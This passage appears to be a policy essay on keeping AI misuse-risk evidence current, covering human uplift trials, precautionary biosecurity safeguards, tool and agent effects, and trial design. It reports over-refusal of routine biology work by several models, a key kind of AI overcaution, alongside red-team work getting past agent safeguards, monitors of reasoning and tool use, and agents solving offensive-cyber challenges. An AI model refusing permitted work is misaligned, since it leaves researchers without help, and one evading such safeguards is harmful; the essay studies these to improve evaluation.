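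Righetti also raises the possibility of a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. Organisers would keep recruiting new participants and observe how they do as new models come out. If each new group included a fresh control arm, the comparison would also account for improvements in ordinary search. The difficulty is recruiting enough participants. With 20 recruits a month, split evenly between the arms, and a 10% success rate without AI, the organisers would expect one success a month in the control arm. Combining six months of data would give 60 people per arm, but those in the AI arm would have used several versions of the product.

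Regular trials would still leave products on sale for months before anyone tested them with people. With trials starting each January and July, a tool launched in February would have no results before September, even if the analysis took no time. Righetti accepts this delay only if the release can be meaningfully reversed. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Righetti says the argument also fails if the stakes between trials are too high or the next trial is too far away.

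Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fail this test most clearly. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) introduces one built for coding, reasoning and agentic work and trained in web search and general tool use. People who download such a model can connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall their copies. A trial six months later could show how dangerous the release had been, but the developer could do little about it.

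## The view that safeguards should not wait for a trial

Some developers no longer wait for a trial result before adding safeguards. As a precaution, they treat a new product as able to help someone cause serious harm, turn on safeguards from the first day, and base their safety claim on those safeguards. An older null result then matters less, because the developers no longer claim that the product lacks the capability.

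*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a choice between two kinds of safety case, or structured argument that a deployment is safe enough. In an "inability" case, the developer uses results on proxy tasks to argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a "control" case, the developer accepts that the model might be able to do it, and argues that measures such as restricting access keep the risk tolerably low. Adding a browser can immediately undermine an inability case, but a control case still holds if the safeguards cover the browser too.

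The main argument for precaution is that leaving safeguards off a dangerous product could do far more harm than adding them to a safe one. Suppose safeguards cause legitimate users to lose 1 unit of work and prevent 100 units of harm if the product is dangerous. They are worth having if the chance of danger is above 1%, so a trial that found no uplift and lowered that chance from 30% to 10% wouldn't change the decision. If the safeguards caused 20 units of lost work, the threshold would be 20%, and the same trial would justify going without them. The precautionary view is therefore strongest when safeguards cause little lost work.

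Righetti estimates in the post for METR that recent classifiers for biological and similar risks took teams of engineers months to build. A company that starts building safeguards only after a trial finds uplift must therefore either delay its product or release it unprotected. Righetti also expects early deployment to reduce the number of harmless requests that safeguards block, because developers can learn from stress tests and customer complaints.

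*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how such a claim could stay current. The developer repeatedly forecasts the risk one month ahead and commits to fixing the deployment within a month if the risk rises towards the threshold. Each piece of evidence then has to stay valid for only about a month. But the forecast must cover the case where the safeguards suddenly stop working, so the developer still needs an uplift estimate for the unprotected model.

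### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had never before used for a deployed model. The protections were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model, but could not rule it out. According to the announcement, Anthropic's policy required the protections for any model not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

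Anthropic had begun preparing before it had the results. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold, but saw progress on proxy tasks and decided to protect its next top model regardless. It then tested the new classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. The protections were ready when Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still investigating whether the model needed them, and noted that this takes longer as models get closer to the threshold.

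Anthropic's *System card* for the release covers a small human trial, expert testing and question sets. The same card covers Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed under the baseline protections, so the company did not apply precaution to everything it released. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether the evaluations supported the decision on Opus 4. But under Anthropic's rule, the evaluations only had to leave open whether the model was dangerous, which is much easier than showing that it was.

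The new classifiers screened what users typed and what the model wrote, at first only for biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a system's safeguards. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. But by September 2026 it treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1, its current threshold for helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons.

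### OpenAI's decisions on deep research and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) rated deep research one level lower, at "Medium", because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. But OpenAI warned that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of helping novices, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. It was already spending more on safeguards. All six biological and chemical evaluations it listed tested the model on sets of questions, without human users.

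By June, OpenAI was arguing for adding safeguards without waiting for trial results. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company was putting safeguards in place while it invested in laboratory studies with novices. Early versions of these safeguards were already running on o3, a model OpenAI rated below High.

In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI reasoned that the agent was a small improvement on models already close to the threshold, and that several such improvements could together push a model over it. This cumulative effect is a problem for anyone who keeps applying an old trial's results to each new release, since each comparison with the previous product may show little change. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been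 "deeply irresponsible".

The capability evidence consisted of question sets, a structured exercise with weapons experts, and hands-on reviews. Eight people from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried the agent, and seven other experts each spent three to five hours with it. None of this evidence compared people with and without the agent. In the same month, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI.

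OpenAI ran such a comparison but reported it as a test of the safeguards. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents. They could use ChatGPT agent for one quiz and only search engines and similar resources for the other. On one topic, they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, the averages were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without.

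OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, roughly 14 to 16 percentage points on these scores. It tested whether the gain was larger than that and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Reversing the test gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, so the quizzes are some evidence against a gain that large, though a ten-point gain on the first topic remains quite possible. They also can't show what the unprotected model could do, because participants used a pre-launch version of the product with safeguards. A low score might mean that the model could give little help or that the safeguards worked.

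The new tools were only part of the reason for the High rating. On 350 questions about fixing virology experiments, the agent with browsing did no better than earlier models. SecureBio found the agent about as good as o3 on tasks that didn't depend on gathering sources, and better on tasks that did. On ten hard questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly while o3 averaged 1.5, although SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. The seven experts rated the agent lower on tasks that required it to act than on questions, perhaps because of technical glitches. Gathering sources seems to have mattered more than the ability to act, and both mattered less than the capabilities earlier models already had.

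The agent apparently changed during SecureBio's testing. It began answering after one short reasoning step instead of a long series of searches, and its scores on some questions fell below o3's. OpenAI's precautionary rating did not depend on knowing which version produced those scores.

OpenAI soon applied the rating to GPT-5's reasoning model in almost the same words, and in May 2026 extended it for the first time to an "Instant" model, GPT-5.5 Instant.

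### What precaution costs biologists

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. An August update cut these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

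This only partly supports Righetti's hope that early deployment would reduce false positives. Anthropic had by then run biology classifiers for about a year, and that didn't prevent a near-total block when a much stronger model arrived. The update suggests that experience helps, but only after a period in which biologists have legitimate requests blocked.

Evidence from outside the company points to the same problem. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, helped introduce a test of AI agents in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. The test has 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that hide a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones.

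Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a single case from September in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on bede.im. They asked several models how a soap-like plant compound removes human cells from clinical samples before DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and Quick, a molecular biologist, graded their answers between 60% and 85%.

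Over-refusal looks rarer in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which covers 52 models and 542 expert-written prompts. Almost every model answered almost every harmless prompt, and the lowest score was 75%. Most of the wrongly refused prompts were close to dangerous topics. One likely reason for the difference is that SecureBio tested individual prompts, while LatchBio's benchmark gave agents whole research tasks. A scientist who uses an agent for laboratory analysis may therefore get far more refusals than a student asking questions.

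Defenders of precaution can reply that developers don't have to treat everyone alike. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer or plan looser safeguards for vetted scientists. This reduces the burden on people the company can verify, but others must wait for better filters. *BioTIER* (2026) offers some encouragement, since it found that models can refuse dangerous requests more often without also refusing harmless ones more often.

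### How safeguard tests go out of date

A safeguard that works in chat may miss the same request when an agent handles it. If someone asks a chatbot for a complete harmful plan, a filter can check the whole request. An agent might split the job into ten searches and calculations that each look like ordinary science, or take the revealing instructions from a file that the filter doesn't scan.

Some evidence of this gap already exists. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some computer-use settings, based on newly developed tests. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the models knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapon development. In LatchBio's benchmark, refusals came most often from filters that acted before the agent began to reason about the task. Models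 with room to reason showed potential to catch more of the real hazards.

Developers can respond by testing safeguards on the agent itself. OpenAI's monitoring system for ChatGPT agent scanned user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers, and the experts who tried to break it had browsing tools. Another group, FAR.AI, spent 40 hours testing it and found three ways to get past some, but not all, of its defences. They thought the agent was more resistant than comparable models, but warned that its safeguards relied heavily on monitoring its reasoning and tool use, which could be a single point of failure.

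OpenAI also considered whether someone could collect individually harmless pieces of information over many sessions. It judged the risk low because novices had gained little in its quizzes. But each quiz lasted an hour, and OpenAI's own analysis of likely attackers assumed they would need weeks or months. The quizzes are weak evidence about such a slow attack, so even a claim based on safeguards can depend on a human study that doesn't match how people would misuse the product.

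Safeguards also change without any new tool. Over about three months in 2026, SecureBio saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rise by almost 30%, with no loss of helpfulness on harmless ones. Refusals by GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell over the same period, while Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. Refusal rates measured in the spring could therefore have been too high or too low by the summer.

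Like benchmarks, these tests are easy to repeat. Anthropic (2026) built an automated system for attacking its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with the bug bounties it ran between April 20 and September 11, 2026. The comparison used the same eight questions on three successive generations of classifiers. A developer with such a system could plausibly retest safeguards every month, as the example safety case requires. But the retests would mostly check for known kinds of attack. SecureBio's benchmark does not yet test jailbreaks.

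Retesting a classifier also won't reveal that someone forgot to switch it on, so each new way of accessing a model adds another place to check. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms. According to Webull, Anthropic found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

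### When the model is free to download

A developer can't tighten the safeguards on open-weight models after release. These models also have weaker protection even before anyone tampers with them. The best open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts.

SecureBio estimated in 2026 that closed models were only about four months ahead of open ones. It concluded that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive models are available for free. If the lag was similar in 2025, open models comparable to those in the Active Site trial existed before the trial's paper came out.

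Supporters can answer that a four-month delay still denies attackers the strongest models and gives others time to improve defences such as DNA order screening. That justifies safeguards on closed models, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to publish a model's weights. If that developer assumes the model is dangerous, the precautionary choice is to withhold the weights or remove the dangerous knowledge before release. Current evidence about what the model can do therefore matters more to an open-weight developer than to a company that can rely on safeguards.

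### The next threshold

A developer that assumes its model has reached one threshold must still show that the model is below the next. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy required it to rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 protections. That was an inability claim, and the evidence for such claims can go out of date.

The same question now arises at CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for models that can replace the rare expertise needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to gentic.news. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty, Webull reported.

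Assuming the worst about a model restricts its developer much more at higher capability levels. Under the framework in OpenAI's deep research card, the company can sell a model rated High if it has strong safeguards. If a model could enable experts to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had adequate safeguards. Assuming that a model has this capability would stop the project, so the decision to continue would again depend on evidence about what the model can do.

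A developer can take intermediate steps instead. Anthropic introduced protections for both CB thresholds, even though it judged that Mythos 5 had reached only one. gentic.news argues for formal warning levels below each threshold. Vetting may work less well for expert-level help, because some of the people able to misuse it could have genuine scientific credentials. Human trials at this level are also harder to run because, as Righetti points out, expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define for novel research. He wants researchers to start piloting such trials now.

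## What browsing, retrieval and agents add to a user's ability

Whether an old chat-only result still supports a claim depends largely on how much more people can do with the same model once they have a browser, a code runner or an agent. Several uplift trials have now used different tools, but they also differ in almost every other respect.

### Seven trials and the tools they allowed

The first two of these trials came out in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study by the research organisation RAND, in which small teams of researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a trial in which biologists and students answered written questions about biological threats. Meta reported its own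 planning exercise that July in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent cyberattack trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. The table also includes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Zhang and colleagues' study of novices, and Amazon's trial.

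| Trial and date of report | Participants | Model | Tools the model had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | 15 small teams, 12 of them in the main comparison | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | None (chat window) | No significant difference in the quality of plans |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biology experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | None (browsing and data analysis off) | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
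| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, July 2024 | Teams of two with low or moderate skill | Llama 3 | Web search, PDF reading, retrieval from stored papers, code execution | No significant difference |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, December 2025 | 10 employees new to laboratory work | o1 | Deep research | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
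| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 biology novices | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Gemini Deep Research, one request an hour | Accuracy about 17% with AI, 5% without (odds ratio 4.16) |
| Aguirre and colleagues, May 2026 | 157 people, from novices to technical users | Several, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Used as chatbots | Mostly no significant difference |
| Gupta and colleagues, July 2026 | 527 people with little relevant training | An Amazon model before release | Not reported | Material uplift for radiological plans only |

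The 2024 studies tested models that developers replaced long ago, and the results were largely inconclusive even then. In the main comparison by Mouton and colleagues, eight teams had AI and four did not. The plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher. In March of that year, Walsh (2024) warned readers not to treat either this study or OpenAI's as conclusive.

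OpenAI switched off browsing and Advanced Data Analysis, its feature for running code, in the trial as a security measure. It acknowledged that such tools could make the model noticeably more useful for this kind of task. A small group of ChatGPT users had first received a browser and a code runner ten months earlier, so the trial tested the model without tools that some users already had.

Meta gave some of its participants far more tools. The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, which could search the web, read PDFs, run Python, and use the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. Meta had also loaded hundreds of relevant scientific papers for the model to search. After six hours of planning, the teams with Llama 3 showed no significant uplift over the control teams.

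The table doesn't establish whether tools add little, as Meta's trial might suggest, or a lot, as Zhang and colleagues' might. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on people, half of them with biology PhDs, who typically finished in about three hours, and experts graded their written answers. Zhang and colleagues tested models about two years newer on novices, who answered benchmark questions and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Any of these differences could explain why Zhang and colleagues found clear uplift and OpenAI did not.

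Tools can also make a difference even when trials with and without them both have null results. Suppose a strong model raises people's scores by 5 points without tools, while a weaker model raises them by 1 point without tools and by 5 with them. Trials of the strong model without tools and the weaker model with tools would give the same result, even though tools added 4 points in the second trial.

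Safeguards complicate the comparison further, because a browser doesn't help much if the model refuses to use it for the task. OpenAI's experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse risky questions. One of the two models in RAND's 2024 study refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. In the cyberattack trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals.

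### Tests that change the tools

To isolate the effect of tools, researchers have to change the tools and keep everything else the same. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) did this for models working without people, testing several leading models with and without tools, mainly web search and code execution. The benchmark has more than 1,900 biology research tasks.

Tools helped substantially when the model had to find a particular paper, patent or clinical trial. They also helped with questions about papers' supplementary files, but models still scored well below their results on the main text. Finding a paper and then reading the right figure in it remained difficult, and tasks that required specialised scientific databases were among the hardest even with tools. A product that can browse the web may therefore still fail to find what a user needs.

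On tasks that involved working with DNA sequences, tools raised scores substantially and narrowed the gaps between models. Laurent and colleagues think code execution was probably responsible, although the models were given web search at the same time. When the question didn't include the sequence and the models had to retrieve it, they did very poorly with or without tools.

These gains probably overstate how much the same tools would help people. A model without web search cannot look anything up, but a person using a chat-only model can search the web and paste in what they find. Participants in the treatment arms of all three 2024 trials and at Los Alamos had ordinary internet access. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly alone and 60% with built-in search. A person might get 45% by searching by hand and consulting the chat-only model, and 60% with the browsing product. Built-in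 search would then add 40 points to the model's score but only 15 to the person's.

RAND tested AI agents on DNA design, keeping the tools the same and changing the model. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary of RAND's report, describes how eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked as agents with a simulated laboratory machine. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably produced designs that met every criterion, including expert review. Older models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 consistently made the same small mistake, which would have stopped their designs from working. A tool effect measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

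Two RAND cybersecurity tests show how quickly a chat-only result can go out of date. The first, a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, used capture-the-flag challenges, in which people break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems. Participants had eight hours, and almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without a chatbot. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

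RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026, and the retest on June 25. The retest describes AI capabilities as of April, so the trial's finding was already a poor guide to what someone could do with an agent when it was published. But the retest changed both the model and the tools. To separate their effects, RAND would also need to run the 2025 models as agents, which requires no participants, and recruit people to use the 2026 models in a plain chat window. Neither study included defenders trying to detect and stop the attack, so success in these exercises doesn't mean success against a well-defended company.

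Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, but results from a contest suggest that agents don't help every beginner. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day event run by the company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams made sizeable gains with agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. These are the company's own figures, and the article describes no random assignment, so teams with and without agents may have differed in other ways. The contest also predates RAND's retest, so the teams may have used weaker agents.

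None of the seven trials in the table randomly assigned some people to use a model with tools and others to use the same model without them. Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift, including their own, and don't describe any of them as varying the tools. The trials with people measure the combined effect of a model and whatever tools it had, so the best controlled evidence on tools comes from models working alone.

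### Sources, checks and calculations

The evidence is easier to interpret when studies separate the ways a tool could help. A browser can find a source or check an answer, a code runner can do a calculation that the user can't, and an agent can carry out a whole step. A product may get much better at one of these without removing the obstacle that stops most people.

In RAND's 2024 study, the highest-scoring of the 15 plans came from an extra team experienced at getting past a model's safeguards. Mouton and colleagues attributed the plan's biology score mainly to the team's careful reading of published research, not to the model. The plan's lead is uncertain because only four experts scored it and it skipped a review that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the case suggests that a research tool could help people who lack the patience or skill to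 read the literature themselves.

How much a search tool adds depends on how hard the source is to find by hand. After reviewing its participants' search histories, OpenAI concluded that relevant papers were easier to find than it had expected. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI gave no advantage on their long design problem because participants already had the key paper. That fits the idea that AI helps people find sources, but the organisers also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and some models refused to help.

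The time users spend checking a model's answers can cancel out the benefit of getting them quickly. One team in RAND's 2024 study said that once its members had verified the model's inconsistent answers, using it might be "a net neutral". A product that looks up its own claims could save users this work and catch mistakes they would have missed, but a confident answer with references may discourage them from checking at all.

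While the Los Alamos researchers were designing their study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button, which held them up. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, switching to o1 with deep research seemed to solve the problem. The switch changed the model, the research tool and how people communicated with the model, so the improvement can't be credited to deep research alone. However, o1's long answers slowed people down.

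In the main pilot, participants with AI succeeded at the first attempt three times as often as those without it. But with five people per arm, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large for the AI arm about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, including with writing prompts. The pilot is therefore very weak evidence of how much deep research helps a novice working alone.

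In Zhang and colleagues' study, correcting errors may have mattered more than finding information. An automated analysis of participants' written responses found that AI access increased the share with major corrections by about 37 percentage points, though the interval runs from 6 to 67. It found no significant change in how often people did independent research. But when participants rated which help was most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose spotting errors. Everyone in the treatment arm had the same tools, so the study can't show whether web access made the corrections possible.

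For calculations, a chat-only model may be almost as useful as one that runs code if the user can program. On one DNA design task in the same study, people with AI averaged 78% and those without it averaged 17%. These participants had Python experience, so they could run code that a model wrote, and a built-in code runner would mainly have saved them copying and pasting. Someone who has never programmed might not have been able to use the same code. A trial that recruits only programmers could therefore miss most of the benefit that code execution brings to other users.

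### When an agent does the step

An agent can take over work that the trial tested people on. *ABC-Bench* tests agents on computer-based biology tasks that need both biology and software expertise, such as writing code for laboratory robots, and all the agents tested outperformed the median expert. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on specialist biology software. The agents could begin to operate it, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. The researchers recommend further tests of whether agents can use such software to design things.

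A chat-only trial measures whether a novice can do a task with advice. When an agent can do the task itself, the trial instead measures whether the novice can use the agent to get it done. This usually matters more for misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to learn a skill that software can supply. But a trial that measures only the final output may reveal little about what the person contributed. A participant who typed one sentence and waited an hour would count the same as one who spent the hour correcting the agent's mistakes.

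The uplift ratio also becomes less useful. If 1 of 50 people solves a hard challenge without AI and 48 of 50 solve it with an agent, the ratio is 48. If nobody in the control arm solves it, the ratio is undefined, although the risk has hardly changed. Researchers would do better to report the success rate in each arm. They would also need harder tasks, since two agents that solve every task look equally capable.

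Giving an agent more of the work could raise performance even if the model stays the same. An agent that needs less direction might close part of the gap that Zhang and colleagues found between novices and models working alone. But the novices did better on hard academic questions, which suggests that removing the person can also lower performance.

Agents might particularly help people who would otherwise give up early. On the easiest challenge in RAND's cyberattack trial, chatbot access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions, and think AI gave them some basic skills, motivation or both. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. An agent could also take novices through the later steps, in which case the chatbot trial's average would be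 too low an estimate of the help agents give.

Physical work limits what today's agents can do for a novice. In RAND's DNA study, an agent using o3 designed a sequence for a harmless fluorescent protein. When people made the DNA and put it into bacteria, the bacteria glowed. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes, but people still had to carry them out. Novices often fail at such work, as most did in both arms of the trial by Hong and colleagues. Even an agent that designs experiments perfectly could therefore leave their success rate almost unchanged, though an agent that controls a laboratory robot might raise it substantially.

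### A three-arm trial of the tool effect

A trial with three arms could measure what the tools add. Researchers would randomly give people the internet alone, the internet plus a chat-only version of the model, or the internet plus the full product. Everyone would attempt the same tasks with the same time limit and the same amount of practice beforehand. The uplift ratio for the full product then splits into two parts:

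full product ÷ internet = (chat-only ÷ internet) × (full product ÷ chat-only)

Suppose 10% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 15% with chat and 24% with the full product. Chat multiplies the success rate by 1.5, and the added tools multiply it by another 1.6, for a total of 2.4. A developer needs the second figure, the tool effect, to apply an older chat-only result to the full product. In the earlier example with a safety limit of 5, the claim about laboratory work held only if new tools multiplied success by less than about 1.9.

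RAND's 2024 study shows that a trial with three arms is feasible. In each of its four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the first model and one had the second. But four teams per arm are far too few, and Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to AI. With the success rates in the example, researchers would need about 300 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 15% to 24%. If the tools made no difference, about 220 people in each AI arm would give an 80% chance of ruling out a factor of 1.9.

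Researchers would need fewer participants if they scored each step instead of only complete success. They could also have each person attempt several matched tasks under different conditions, which would largely cancel out differences in ability. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten of their participants, who alternated between working with and without AI. In an agent trial, though, someone who has watched an agent solve one task may copy its method on the next, even with only a chat window. Randomizing the order would help researchers detect this but wouldn't prevent it. For laboratory work that takes weeks, separate groups are probably the only practical choice.

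The full-product arm should include everything a customer gets. Leaving out the browser or the connections to a user's files would simplify the trial, but it would recreate the gap between what the trial tests and what customers use. Testing every combination of search, code execution and agents would require eight AI arms, so researchers could test individual tools later if the full product made a difference.

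The chat-only arm needs the same underlying model as the full product, which may require the developer's cooperation if the product uses a specially trained version. The safeguards should match too. If the full product refuses more often, its tools may look useless only because the model refused to use them. A developer who wants to test the product as sold can keep its normal safeguards, but the trial then measures the combined effect of the tools and safeguards.

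Researchers must also decide what counts as "the internet". Zhang and colleagues had their control participants avoid AI summaries in search results, so their trial compares having AI with not having it. Reflection AI instead compared its Beam model with existing open-weight models and, drawing partly on a human uplift study, judged that Beam adds an immaterial amount to biological weapons capability. Beam could pass that comparison even if it and the other models all gave people substantial uplift over ordinary search. Adding a fourth arm with a free open model would let researchers measure uplift over both ordinary search and existing open models.

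Some participants in the full-product arm will never open the agent, and others will delegate the whole task to it. Researchers should still compare everyone by the arm they were assigned to, because people who choose to use an agent may be more capable to begin with. Logs showing whether the participant or the agent did each step would help explain the result. For example, if most participants used the agent only to search, the trial would be weak evidence about what happens once people learn to delegate.

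For tasks done entirely on a computer, researchers can first run the agent alone, as RAND did for under $20. If it solves everything with simple prompts, the developer knows that a null result from an older chat-only trial offers little reassurance about the new product, and can act before recruiting participants. If the agent fails, a person might still supply what it lacks, such as the correction that would have fixed the older models' DNA designs. The three-arm trial is most useful when the agent fails, and for physical tasks that no agent can attempt alone.

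## Why the 2025 laboratory trial found little uplift, and whether that still holds

A null result from practical laboratory work should stay valid longest if novices failed at the handwork. If they failed because a chatbot gave them bad advice, the next release might give better advice. The reason participants failed matters a lot in Active Site's trial because it was the largest of its kind when it came out.

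### What the novices had to do

The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the methods involved. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. After everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm.

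Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones, and get the procedure to work, with as many attempts as they liked. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants also did a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. Couriers grouped the two arms' samples together before passing them on, so the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

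The trial was harder than a real project in some ways, because participants could read online forums but couldn't post questions, send messages or study at home. It was easier in others, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project.

### Results by task

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

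| Task | Internet arm | AI arm | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

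None of these differences is statistically significant. Active Site notes in its summary that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79.

The team expected 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, and chose a sample large enough to detect that gap 90% of the time. Only 6.6% of the internet arm completed them. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% of the AI arm succeeding. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, to about 17%, roughly one time in four. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

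Several smaller signs favoured the AI arm. Its members succeeded about six days sooner at keeping cells alive, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI arm than of the internet arm reached the step. The steps aren't independent evidence, because someone who starts a task early tends to stay ahead at every later step. Only people who had succeeded with cells could attempt the virus task. Of those, 26% of the AI arm and 21% of the internet arm produced the virus, so about half of the AI arm's apparent lead on that task came from its higher success rate with cells.

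After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It gives an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the main result's by coincidence. The model estimates success at a single task from every participant's record at all five, while the main result measures completion of three tasks and depends on nine successes.

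A developer who cites "2.62" should say which of these it means. An uplift of 2.62 on each of three tasks would multiply to about 18 for the whole set, but the real figure would have to be lower because more than half of the novices could already keep cells alive without AI.

### What forecasters had expected

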